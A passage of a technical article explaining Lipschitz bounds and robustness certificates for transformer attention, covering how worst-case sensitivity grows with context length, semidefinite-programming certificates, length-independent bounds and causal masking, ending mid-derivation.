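# How certificates for transformer attention grow with context length

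## Attention, sensitivity bounds and certificates

Attention is the operation that combines information from different places in the input of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The input to attention is a sequence of $n$ vectors called tokens, each with $d$ coordinates. In a language model, a token starts out as the vector for a word or a piece of a word, and the context length $n$ is the number of tokens that attention processes at once. A certificate for attention is a number with a proof that, over a stated set of inputs, the output never moves more than that many times as far as the input.

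Researchers want such numbers because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that flips a network's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in sensitivity limits, points out that tests against known attacks guarantee nothing about perturbations that nobody tried. A certificate covers all of those perturbations, but the proved number may be far above the true worst case.

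### What attention computes

The standard form goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token $x_i$ into a query $q_i$ (what the token looks for), a key $k_i$ (what other tokens match it on) and a value $v_i$ (what it passes on). The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$:

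$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights form the $n \times n$ attention matrix $P$, where row $i$ contains the weights used to compute the output at position $i$. Each output $y_i$ is therefore a weighted average of the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, the softmax would operate in regions where its gradients almost vanish. This whole computation is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, and combines their outputs with another linear map.

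An example with three tokens of one coordinate each shows the mechanism. Let all three matrices be the number 1, so that every token is its own query, key and value, and let the tokens be $0, 1, -1$. The first token has query 0, so all its scores are 0 and it reads everything equally. The second has scores $0, 1, -1$, whose exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing by their sum gives the second row below, and the third row follows in the same way:

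$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.333 & 0.333 & 0.333 \\ 0.245 & 0.665 & 0.090 \\ 0.245 & 0.090 & 0.665 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y \approx (0,\; 0.575,\; -0.575).$$

Swapping tokens 2 and 3 swaps outputs 2 and 3 and leaves the other outputs unchanged. This property, called permutation equivariance, holds for attention at any context length.

Language models that generate text must predict each token from the earlier ones, so they apply a causal mask, which sets the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The corresponding weights become zero and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, $P$ becomes lower triangular. In the example, the first token attends only to itself. The second attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.269 and 0.731, so its output rises from 0.575 to 0.731, while the last row is unchanged. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024)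 describe output $i$ of the masked map as the $i$-th output of ordinary attention on the first $i$ tokens alone. A masked layer is therefore equivalent to a set of unmasked problems of length $1, 2, \dots, n$, and the order of its tokens matters.

### How far the output can move

"How far" needs a ruler, and for a sequence there are two natural ones. The Frobenius norm adds up the squares over all tokens and coordinates, and the max-token norm looks only at the longest token:

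$$\|X\|_F = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|X\|_{\max} = \max_i |x_i| .$$

If every token moves by 0.1, the max-token norm of the change is 0.1 at any context length. Its Frobenius norm is $0.1\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens, or 1 for 100 tokens and 10 for 10,000. The two norms are equal when only one token moves.

Given a norm, the Lipschitz constant of a map $f$ on a set of inputs is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of the set:

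$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{X \neq Y} \frac{\|f(X) - f(Y)\|}{\|X - Y\|} .$$

The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio for very small changes around one input $X$. For such changes $f$ behaves like its Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, so the local constant is the norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. (If inputs and outputs are measured in the Frobenius norm, this is the Jacobian's largest singular value.) On a convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local ones. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that the argument needs convexity because it follows the straight line between two points, and that line must stay in the set.

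At the tokens $0, 1, -1$ of the example, without the mask, the local constant in the Frobenius norm is about 1.5. When the tokens are spread out to $0, 10, -10$, it rises to about 67. The first token still has query 0, so it attends equally to all three tokens and its output is 0. But moving it from 0 to 0.1 changes its scores to 0.01, 1 and $-1$, which shifts the weights toward the token at 10 and raises the output to about 5.8.

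Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to token $i$ contains the variance of the tokens under the weights in row $i$ of $P$. With one token at zero and the others free to spread, that variance has no upper limit, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, in any $p$-norm. This happens because the scores are products of tokens, so a small change in one token can change the weights a lot when another token is far away. The softmax alone, as a function of its scores, has Lipschitz constant ½, according to Luo and colleagues.

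Any certificate for standard attention must therefore be restricted to a bounded set of inputs, typically all sequences whose tokens have norm at most some radius $R$. This restriction is fairly realistic because transformers pass their tokens through normalization layers, which rescale each token separately. Castin and colleagues observe that this confines the inputs of attention to a ball whose radius depends only on the layer's learned parameters, not on $n$.

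### From a sensitivity bound to a certified radius

Take a network that gives a score to each of several classes and answers with the highest. (A language model choosing the next token fits this description.) Let $m$ be the margin, the winner's score minus the runner-up's, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the map from input to scores. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the vector of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The difference between two of its entries is the inner product with a vector that has one entry $1$, one entry $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the difference changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L r$. The answer cannot change as long as

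$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\, L} .$$

This is the certified radius of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With a margin of 3 and $L = 6$ it is 0.35, and with $L = 60$ it is 0.035. Some authors, including Brau and colleagues, call the radius the certificate, rather than the bound on $L$, but either can be computed from the other if the margin is known. They also warn that the radius guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that gives a wrong answer with a large margin also gets a radius.

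Any proved upper bound on $L$ gives a valid radius, though a smaller one than the exact $L$ would give. The simplest upper bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants, because a composition stretches distances by at most the product of the individual factors. A tenfold larger bound for one attention layer can then reduce the radius by a factor of ten, so a layer bound that grows with context length would shrink the radius certified for the whole network.

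For an image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the true Lipschitz constant. They estimated the true constant by searching for steep gradients, and because the search can miss the steepest ones, the factor of 40 may be too high. Still, the other gaps between the certificate and an actual attack were only factors of about 1.1 and 1.8, so most of the looseness seems to have come from the bounding method. That is a good reason to look for a better method.

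### A certificate as a matrix inequality

Semidefinite programming offers one. The idea is to forget what a nonlinear function is and keep only an inequality that it always satisfies. Take a function $\varphi$ of one number whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, is an example, and so is the hyperbolic tangent. Feed it two inputs that differ by $\Delta$ and write $\delta$ for the difference of the outputs. Then $\delta$ lies between 0 and $\Delta$, whichever sign $\Delta$ has, and this is the same as

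$$\delta\,(\Delta - \delta) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

This is a quadratic constraint. It holds for every pair of inputs, and it no longer mentions $\varphi$.

Now certify the small network $f(x) = c\,\varphi(wx)$, with $w = 2$ and $c = 3$. If the input moves by $\Delta x$, the argument of $\varphi$ moves by $w\,\Delta x$ and the output by $c\,\delta$. The aim is a number $\rho$ with $c^2\delta^2 \le \rho\,\Delta x^2$ for all possible moves, because $\sqrt{\rho}$ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Choose a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, and ask for the stronger statement

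$$\rho\,\Delta x^2 - c^2\delta^2 \;\ge\; 2\lambda\,\delta\,(w\,\Delta x - \delta) \qquad \text{for all real } \Delta x,\ \delta .$$

The right-hand side is never negative for moves that the network can actually make, so the stronger statement implies the one wanted. What makes it useful is that it ranges over all pairs of real numbers, possible or not, and a quadratic expression is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite:

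$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho & -\lambda w \\ -\lambda w & 2\lambda - c^2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The entries are linear in the unknowns $\rho$ and $\lambda$, so this is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimizing $\rho$ subject to it is a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of convex problem with reliable numerical solvers.

The tiny case can be solved by hand. A symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries and its determinant are nonnegative, so with the numbers above the condition is $\rho\,(2\lambda - 9) \ge 4\lambda^2$. Every feasible multiplier $\lambda$ gives a valid Lipschitz bound, and the optimization picks the smallest. No $\rho$ works for $\lambda = 4$. For $\lambda = 5$ the smallest possible $\rho$ is 100, which certifies a bound of 10, and for $\lambda = 6$ it is 48, which certifies about 6.9. The best choice is $\lambda = 9$, where $\rho =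 36$ certifies a bound of 6, which is the exact Lipschitz constant for ReLU.

Multiplying the layer norms would also have given $2 \times 3 = 6$, so the SDP's benefit appears only with a second neuron. With ReLU, $\varphi(x) + \varphi(-x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the layer norms is $\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2} = 2$. The SDP, with a quadratic constraint and a multiplier for each neuron, returns exactly 1, because the two constraints together rule out both neurons moving the output in the same direction. But the second neuron adds a second multiplier and enlarges the matrix to $3 \times 3$. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) used this construction in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* to build LipSDP, a method for whole feed-forward networks.

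Attention does not fit the template directly. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores in its row, and each score is a product of two unknown tokens, while the template requires a linear function of the input.

### Two kinds of growth

As the context length $n$ grows, the certified sensitivity bound can rise, which shrinks the certified radius. The computation needed to obtain the bound can also grow until it is infeasible. These two problems are easy to confuse because both are called a failure to scale, but either can occur without the other.

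A closed formula is the clearest example of a bound that grows with context length but takes constant computation to evaluate. For tokens in a ball of fixed radius $R$, Castin and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens, $n$. The formula uses the norms of the weight matrices, $R$ and $n$, so evaluating it takes the same arithmetic for ten tokens as for a million.

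In the reverse case, the certificate grows with $n$ but the Lipschitz constant does not. Applying the small network $3\varphi(2x)$ separately to each of $n$ one-coordinate tokens gives a map whose Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm is 6 for every $n$. An SDP that represents each token separately has $n$ multipliers and a $2n \times 2n$ matrix, so at 1,000 tokens a solver handles a matrix with 2,000 rows to return the same constant. Unlike tokens in attention, these tokens never interact, so one $2 \times 2$ block would have been enough.

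A sensitivity bound for attention does not always have to grow with context length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a bound of $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|))$, which depends on the sizes of the values, queries and keys but not on the sequence length $n$. Such a bound is specific to the norm in which it is proved, and converting it to another norm can make it depend on $n$.

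Finding the exact worst case can take a prohibitive amount of computation even when the context is short. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives bounds that do not depend on the number of keys, but it also proves that finding the exact worst case of one head is NP-hard with just two tokens, which means that no efficient general method exists on the usual assumptions. In that construction, both tokens vary in boxes, one of them supplies the query, and the values are fixed. Since there are only two tokens, the difficulty must come from their dimension and from the product of query and key. The difficulty disappears if the scores themselves range over a box, because sorting then finds the worst case. The paper also gives an exact answer for a fixed query with keys that vary independently.

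## Why the worst-case bound grows with the square root of the length

The square root arises when many positions attend to the same token, so changing that token changes all of their outputs. Finding what else can contribute requires the Jacobian of attention.

### Three paths from a token to an output

The query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$ affect the scores only through their product, so we can define $A = K^\top Q/\sqrt{d_k}$ and write the score as $s_{ij} = x_i^\top A^\top x_j$. If every token $x_j$ moves by a small amount $\epsilon_j$, the score changes by $x_i^\top A^\top \epsilon_j$ because the key of token $j$ moves, and by $x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i$ because the query of token $i$ moves.

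Raising all the scores in a row equally leaves the softmax unchanged. What matters is how far the change in $s_{ij}$ exceeds the weighted average change in its row, and the weight $P_{ij}$ changes by $P_{ij}$ times that excess. With $\bar x_i = \sum_j P_{ij} x_j$ for the average token that position $i$ reads, and $V$ for the value matrix, output $i$ changes by

$$\underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\epsilon_j}_{\text{value path}} \;+\; \underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-\bar x_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top \epsilon_j}_{\text{key path}} \;+\; \underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-\bar x_i)\,x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{query path}} .$$

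Castin and colleagues start the proof of their $\sqrt n$ bound from this formula.

In the earlier example, with tokens $0, 1, -1$ and all matrices equal to 1, moving the second token up by a small $\epsilon$ raises the second output by $1.372\epsilon$: $0.665\epsilon$ through the value path, $0.283\epsilon$ through the key path and $0.424\epsilon$ through the query path. The paths can also have opposite effects. Moving the third token up by $\epsilon$ instead raises the second output by $0.090\epsilon$ through the value path. But it also raises the third token's score with position 2, which gives more weight to a token far below position 2's weighted average. This lowers the second output by $0.142\epsilon$, for a net fall of $0.052\epsilon$.

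The query path connects output $i$ only to token $i$. A change in one token can affect all $n$ outputs through the value and key paths, so any growth with $n$ has to come from those two paths.

### A token that every position reads

Suppose that all $n$ positions put their whole weight on one token, the hub. Every output then equals the hub's value. If the hub moves by $\epsilon$ and $V$ is the identity, $n$ outputs each move by $\epsilon$. The Frobenius norm of the output change is $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ and that of the input change is $\epsilon$, so the ratio is $\sqrt n$. (In the max-token norm the same move has ratio 1.)

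A softmax weight approaches 1 quickly as its score rises above the others, though it never reaches 1. Suppose there are 100 tokens with one coordinate each, a hub at 6 and ninety-nine others at 3, and all matrices equal 1. A token at 3 has score 18 with the hub and score 9 with every other token, so it gives the hub a weight of $1/(1+99e^{-9}) \approx 0.988$. Moving the hub from 6 to 6.1 raises its own output by 0.1 and each of the other ninety-nine outputs by about 0.108. The Euclidean norm of the output change is about 1.08, or 10.8 times the input change. This ratio slightly exceeds $\sqrt{100}$ because moving the hub also raises its scores and therefore its weights.

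In the opposite case, uniform attention, every weight is $1/n$, so moving a single token by $\epsilon$ shifts each output by only $\epsilon/n$, and the combined shift has norm $\epsilon/\sqrt n$. The worst case is when all tokens shift together. The outputs then shift by the same amount as the tokens, so the value path has norm 1 at any length.

A general limit covers everything in between. Each row of $P$ forms a weighted average, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Summing over the rows gives

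$$\sum_i \Big|\sum_j P_{ij}\epsilon_j\Big|^2 \;\le\; \sum_j c_j\,|\epsilon_j|^2, \qquad c_j = \sum_i P_{ij},$$

so the norm of $P$ is at most the square root of its largest column sum. The column sum $c_j$ is the total attention that token $j$ receives. All the column sums add up to $n$, so the largest lies between 1 (uniform attention) and $n$ (a perfect hub). Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the same limit. They also point to "attention sinks", tokens that collect an excessive share of the attention in trained transformers, so hubs are not just a mathematician's construction.

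The limit can be loose. If each of 1,000 positions gives a tenth of its weight to one token and spreads the rest evenly, the largest column sum is 100 and the limit is 10, but the norm of $P$ is only about 3.3. The limit is exact for a perfect hub and for uniform attention. Forcing every column to sum to one, as every row does, removes the growth. *Sinkhorn* heads do this, and *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives a bound for them that does not depend on the sequence length.

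### Why the tokens must stay in a ball

The value path amplifies a change by at most a factor of $\sqrt n\,\|V\|$, wherever the tokens are. The other two paths contain products of tokens and have no such limit. When token $i$ is zero, as in the proof by Kim and colleagues, the key path into output $i$ vanishes because it contains $x_i$ as a factor, so the unlimited growth in that output comes from the query path alone. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not limit this growth, but a variant that scores tokens by their distance from each other does.

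The constant is finite on a ball because a continuously differentiable map has bounded derivatives on any closed and bounded set. The size of the ball depends on the normalization layer. RMSNorm, a common type, rescales each token to length $\sqrt d$ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If $d = 768$ and all gains are 1, every token has length $R = \sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and adds a learned offset, which puts the tokens on an ellipsoid centered at that offset.

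If the certificate also covers normalization, the normalization's constant multiplies the attention bound. Dividing a token by its norm is very sensitive near zero, where a tiny move can reverse the token's direction. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the stabilized version has a finite constant because it includes a small positive number $\varepsilon$. This constant doesn't depend on $n$, but it may be large.

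The unbounded growth is also rarer than a reader of the theorem might expect. Castin and colleagues fix a sequence $X$ in the unit ball and multiply all its tokens by a growing factor $R$. If every position has a single highest-scoring token, the softmax concentrates nearly all its weight on that token exponentially fast. The key and query paths carry a factor $R^2$, but the exponential decay outweighs it. This leaves only the value path's contribution, so the local Lipschitz constant is at most about $\|V\|\sqrt n$ for large $R$. The argument does not cover sequences with ties for the highest score, but they form a set of measure zero. Kim's construction has such a tie because a token at zero has the same score with every token. For the tokens $0, 10, -10$, the local constant was 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 1 breaks the tie and lowers the constant to about 1.4.

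This does not give a certificate, because an attacker can look for the ties. The closer a sequence is to a tie, the larger $R$ must be before the limit is accurate, so no single $R$ works for all sequences. Castin and colleagues also call the regime an oversimplified model of attention, since real attention rows usually have several sizeable weights.

### The upper bound

For tokens in a ball of radius $R$, the important quantity is $a = \|A\|R^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest singular value of $A$. No score can exceed $a$ in absolute value. The three paths then have the following limits, each to be multiplied by $\|V\|$:

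- The value path is at most $\sqrt n$, by the column-sum limit.
- The key path is at most $a\sqrt n$. The factor $x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j$ is at most $\|A\|R\,|\epsilon_j|$, and the weighted variance of points in a ball of radius $R$ is at most $R^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the key path into output $i$ to $a\,(\sum_j P_{ij}|\epsilon_j|^2)^{1/2}$. Squaring and summing over $i$ brings back the column sums.
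- The query path is at most $a$, by the same variance bound, and does not grow with $n$.

Castin and colleagues combine these with the inequality $(u+v+w)^2 \le 3(u^2+v^2+w^2)$. Their Theorem 3.3 reads

$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}.$$

The proof in their appendix actually arrives at $n+1$ where the theorem has $4n+1$. The theorem is still true, but for large $a$ it is about twice as large as it needs to be. Yudin and colleagues give $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2a)$. Simply adding up the three limits above, which the triangle inequality allows, gives $\|V\|\big((1+a)\sqrt n + a\big)$. For $\|V\| = 1$ and $a = 10$ the numbers are:

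| Bound | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, as stated | 1,097 | 34,684 |
| Castin and colleagues, with $n+1$ | 551 | 17,407 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 664 | 21,000 |
| Sum of the three limits | 358 | 11,010 |

Making the context 1,000 times longer multiplies the bound in every row by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The constants in front of the square root differ by a factor of three, and they depend more on the method of proof than on attention.

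Some details of real layers change the constant but not the growth rate. With several heads, the bound is at most the sum of the individual heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. Biases on the queries enlarge the constant, but biases on the keys have no effect because they shift all the scores in a row equally. A refined version of the theorem replaces $\|A\|R^2$ with the largest $|Ax_i|$ times the largest distance between two tokens. This helps after LayerNorm, where the learned offset is the same for all tokens and can increase $R$ without moving them farther apart.

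Older bounds grew much faster with length. Yudin and colleagues quote one from Specformer, a 2024 method for training image transformers, that contains the factor $n(n+1)\|X\|_F^2$. For tokens in a ball of radius $R$, $\|X\|_F^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, so the factor can grow cubically with $n$. At $n = 1{,}000$ it reaches about $10^9 R^2$, while $\sqrt n$ is about 32. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still list the $\sqrt n$ bound as the tighter one.

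A worse rate in $n$ does not always mean a worse number for a given input, though. Yudin and colleagues' main result keeps the attention weights in the formula:

$$\|V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\Big), \qquad M_i = \mathrm{diag}(P_i) - P_i^\top P_i .$$

Here $P_i$ is row $i$ of the attention matrix and $M_i$ is the derivative of the softmax in that row. The norm of $M_i$ is at most ½. It falls to zero when the row puts all its weight on one token, and it is $1/n$ when the row is uniform. The factor $\|X\|^2$, the squared largest singular value of the token matrix, can grow linearly with $n$, so this bound is the weaker of the two in the worst case, though it was the tighter one on an image transformer with 196 tokens. The bound describes sensitivity at one input, and a certificate over a region would need the bound's largest value in that region.

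### How long the hub lasts

When $V$ is the identity, Castin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that the growth is real and not just an artifact of the upper bound. Their proof builds a hub using an eigenvector $u$ of $A$ with a real eigenvalue $\gamma$, which is a direction that $A$ only rescales or reverses.

If $\gamma$ is negative, the hub goes to $Ru$ and all other tokens go to $-Ru$. Opposite tokens then have a high score and equal ones a low score, with a difference of $2|\gamma|R^2$. If $\gamma$ is positive, the others go to $\tfrac{R}{2}u$ and the difference is only $\gamma R^2/4$. (Halfway is the best choice along this line. Closer to zero, all the scores become small, and closer to the hub the ordinary tokens score almost as high as the hub does.) Taking the better of the two options, with $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ the smallest and largest real eigenvalues,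 gives

$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \max\!\big(-\gamma_{\min},\ \gamma_{\max}/8\big).$$

The fraction $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma})$ is the attention weight that an ordinary token gives the hub. When $n \le 1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$, this weight is at least one half, and the Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. Beyond that length, the ordinary tokens together receive more weight than the hub.

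The range depends heavily on the sign of the eigenvalues. With $a = 10$ and an eigenvalue of $-\|A\|$, it extends to about 490 million tokens. If all eigenvalues are positive and the largest is $\|A\|$, it ends at 13. That does not show that the growth stops at 13 tokens, only that this particular arrangement no longer proves it. For trained BERT and GPT-2 models, Castin and colleagues report values of $R^2\gamma$ between about 100 and 1,000, which puts the end of the range far beyond any practical context length. (On ordinary text, the sensitivity they measured grew more slowly than $\sqrt n$ in BERT, but in pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster, because the size of the tokens there depends on the sequence length.)

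So the rate is right, but the two bounds are still far apart. Suppose $A$ has the eigenvalue $-\|A\|$. At $a = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$ the lower bound is then about 32 and the theorem's upper bound about 1,100. Most of the difference closes with a little care. The lower bound ignores the key path, which contributes most when the hub has to compete for its weight. Leave the ordinary tokens at $-Ru$ and pull the hub back towards them until it receives exactly half of their weight. Each ordinary output then moves by $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ln(n-1)$ times the hub's movement along $u$, and the ratio for the whole sequence is at least

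$$\sqrt{n-1}\,\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ln(n-1)\Big),$$

which is about 70 at 1,000 tokens. With the sum of the three limits from above, the true worst case for such an $A$ lies between 70 and 358. The logarithm also means that the growth within this range is slightly faster than a pure square root.

### A bound that does not depend on length

Replacing every token with $k$ copies of itself splits each attention weight into $k$ equal parts and leaves the outputs unchanged. If the copies of a token move together, the ratio of output change to input change also stays the same, so the Lipschitz constant for $kn$ tokens is at least as large as for $n$. The constant never falls again after the hub has lost its majority. The outputs depend only on which tokens occur and in what proportions, so we can treat attention as a map on distributions of tokens that does not depend on $n$. Castin and colleagues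 call this the mean-field regime.

They measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which is the root-mean-square distance that mass has to travel when it takes the cheapest route from one distribution to the other. For a small change in $n$ tokens, the cheapest route takes each token to its own new position. The distance is then the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt n$, and this factor cancels in the ratio. Any Lipschitz constant for distributions therefore also holds for sequences of every length. The result is

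$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \|V\|\,\big(1+3\|A\|R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The estimate comes from calculations in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023). *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) had already used a related distance that can compare sequences of different lengths. Castin and colleagues only outline the argument, but *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?* (2024) gives it in full and extends it to several heads.

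An attention output is a fraction. Its numerator averages $e^{s}Vy$ over all tokens $y$, where $s$ is the score of $y$, and its denominator averages $e^{s}$. In a ball, $e^s$ lies between $e^{-a}$ and $e^{a}$. A shift in the distribution changes the numerator at a rate of at most $(1+a)e^{a}\|V\|$. The denominator is at least $e^{-a}$, so dividing by it gives a rate of at most $(1+a)e^{2a}\|V\|$. The change in the denominator adds at most $a\,e^{2a}\|V\|$, and the movement of the query adds at most $a\|V\|$. The sum is no larger than the stated bound.

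The price of independence from $n$ is the exponential. For $\|V\| = 1$ and $a = 10$ the bound is $31e^{20}$, or about $1.5\times10^{10}$, while Theorem 3.3 gives about 35,000 for a million tokens. The two formulas meet at about $1.9\times10^{17}$ tokens. For large $a$ the meeting point is roughly $\tfrac34 e^{4a}$, so it is very sensitive to the size of the scores:

| $a=\|A\|R^2$ | Length-free bound | Tokens at which Theorem 3.3 reaches it | $e^{2a}$ |
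|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 58 | 7 |
| 2 | 382 | 2,900 | 55 |
| 3 | 4,030 | 147,000 | 403 |
| 5 | 352,000 | $4.1\times10^{8}$ | 22,000 |
| 10 | $1.5\times10^{10}$ | $1.9\times10^{17}$ | $4.9\times10^{8}$ |

The last column shows where the growth really has to level off, and it is much earlier. In a ball, no weight $P_{ij}$ can exceed $e^{a}/(n\,e^{-a}) = e^{2a}/n$. A column has $n$ entries, so its sum is at most $e^{2a}$, whatever the length. The value and key paths both obey the column-sum limit, which means that $e^{a}$ can replace $\sqrt n$ in their bounds. This gives a length-free bound of

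$$\|V\|\,\big((1+a)e^{a}+a\big),$$

which is about 242,000 for $a = 10$ instead of 15 billion. The sum of the three limits reaches this value at exactly $n = e^{2a}$ tokens.

The worst-case bound leaves little room for further improvement, because Castin and colleagues also prove that near $n = e^{2\gamma R^2}$, for large $R$, the Lipschitz constant is at least about $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$. If $\gamma = \|A\|$ and $a = 10$, this lower bound is about 110,000. It again comes from a hub arrangement, with one token against all the others.

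The length-free bounds are of no practical use for the trained models in the study. Since $a$ is at least $R^2\gamma$, it is at least about 100, and even the smaller of the two formulas then exceeds $10^{45}$. The growth levels off only beyond $10^{86}$ tokens, so the $\sqrt n$ bounds are more useful at any length a model could process.

### With a causal mask

The three paths also exist in masked attention, with every sum running only over the positions up to $i$. The limits for the paths, the $\sqrt n$ bound and the large-radius result all carry over. Castin and colleagues state the bound for masked attention with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, quote it with $4n+1$, which is valid but looser.) The hub's position now matters. A token can influence only its own output and later ones, so a hub at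 the start of the sequence can influence all $n$ outputs and one at the end only its own.

Castin and colleagues give the same length-free bound, $\|V\|(1+3a)e^{2a}$, for masked attention, but it fails for small $a$. With two tokens, $A = 0$ and $V = 1$, the formula gives 1. Output 1 is token 1, and output 2 is the average of both tokens. Moving token 1 by 0.1 therefore moves the outputs by 0.1 and 0.05, a ratio of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. The error seems to be in a step of the proof that bounds the change in each output by the change in the token at the same position, although the output also depends on all the earlier tokens.

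A masked layer also has a finite worst case that holds for every length, with a slightly larger constant. Row $i$ of a masked attention matrix has only $i$ nonzero entries, so its weights are at most $e^{2a}/i$, and the value path is at most $e^{2a}$ times a running average of the token changes. By Hardy's inequality, the running averages of a sequence have at most twice its Euclidean norm, so the value path is at most $2e^{2a}\|V\|$. The key path is at most $4a\,e^{2a}\|V\|$, since no token is further than $2R$ from the average, and the query path is at most $a\|V\|$ as before. The total is $\|V\|\big((2+4a)e^{2a}+a\big)$, or about $2\times10^{10}\|V\|$ for $a = 10$.

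## How the choice of norm changes the growth

In the hub example, the ratio is $\sqrt n$ because the Frobenius norm combines the movements of all $n$ outputs, each of which moves only as far as the hub. In the max-token norm, a bound only has to control one output at a time, and each output is a weighted average of values, however many tokens there are.

### How much the weights can change

When the tokens move, the weights in the average change too, so the bound needs a limit on that change. Suppose one row of scores changes from $s$ to $s'$, and write $\sigma$ for the softmax. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* proves

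$$\|\sigma(s)-\sigma(s')\|_1 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{range}(s-s') \;\le\; \|s-s'\|_\infty .$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the row's weights. The range is the largest entry of $s-s'$ minus the smallest, and $\|s-s'\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. The number of keys does not appear.

The proof uses the rule from the previous section that each weight changes by its own size times the excess of its score change over the weighted average change. The absolute values of these weight changes add up to the weighted average distance of the score changes from their mean. This distance is at most half the range of the score changes, and it equals half the range when half the weight is on keys with the largest score change and half is on keys with the smallest. With two equally weighted keys, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the weights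 by a total of 0.0997, just under the limit of 0.1. With 1,000 equally weighted keys, raising half of the scores by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1 gives the same total, spread over more keys.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the Lipschitz constant of the softmax is exactly ½ for every $p \ge 1$ when the same $\ell_p$ norm measures scores and weights. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had reported ¼. For $p=\infty$, no single weight changes by more than half the largest score change.

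For attention, the first inequality is more useful, because an output depends on the sum of the weight changes. Bounding that sum using the largest weight change would introduce a factor of $n$. So even when the softmax constant doesn't depend on context length, the attention bound may still depend on it. Nair also improves a Frobenius-type bound for cosine attention, a variant that rescales queries and keys to unit length. The better softmax constant removes a factor of 2, but the bound still has a term that grows with $n^2$.

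### The max-token bound

Take two sequences $X$ and $X'$ in the ball of radius $R$, and suppose that no token differs between them by more than $\epsilon$. Replacing the key token changes the score $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$ by at most $\|A\|R\epsilon$, and so does replacing the query token. The scores therefore change by at most $2\|A\|R\epsilon$, and by the softmax inequality the weights in a row change by at most the same amount in total. The output changes by

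$$y_i'-y_i \;=\; V\sum_j P'_{ij}\,(x'_j-x_j) \;+\; V\sum_j (P'_{ij}-P_{ij})\,x_j .$$

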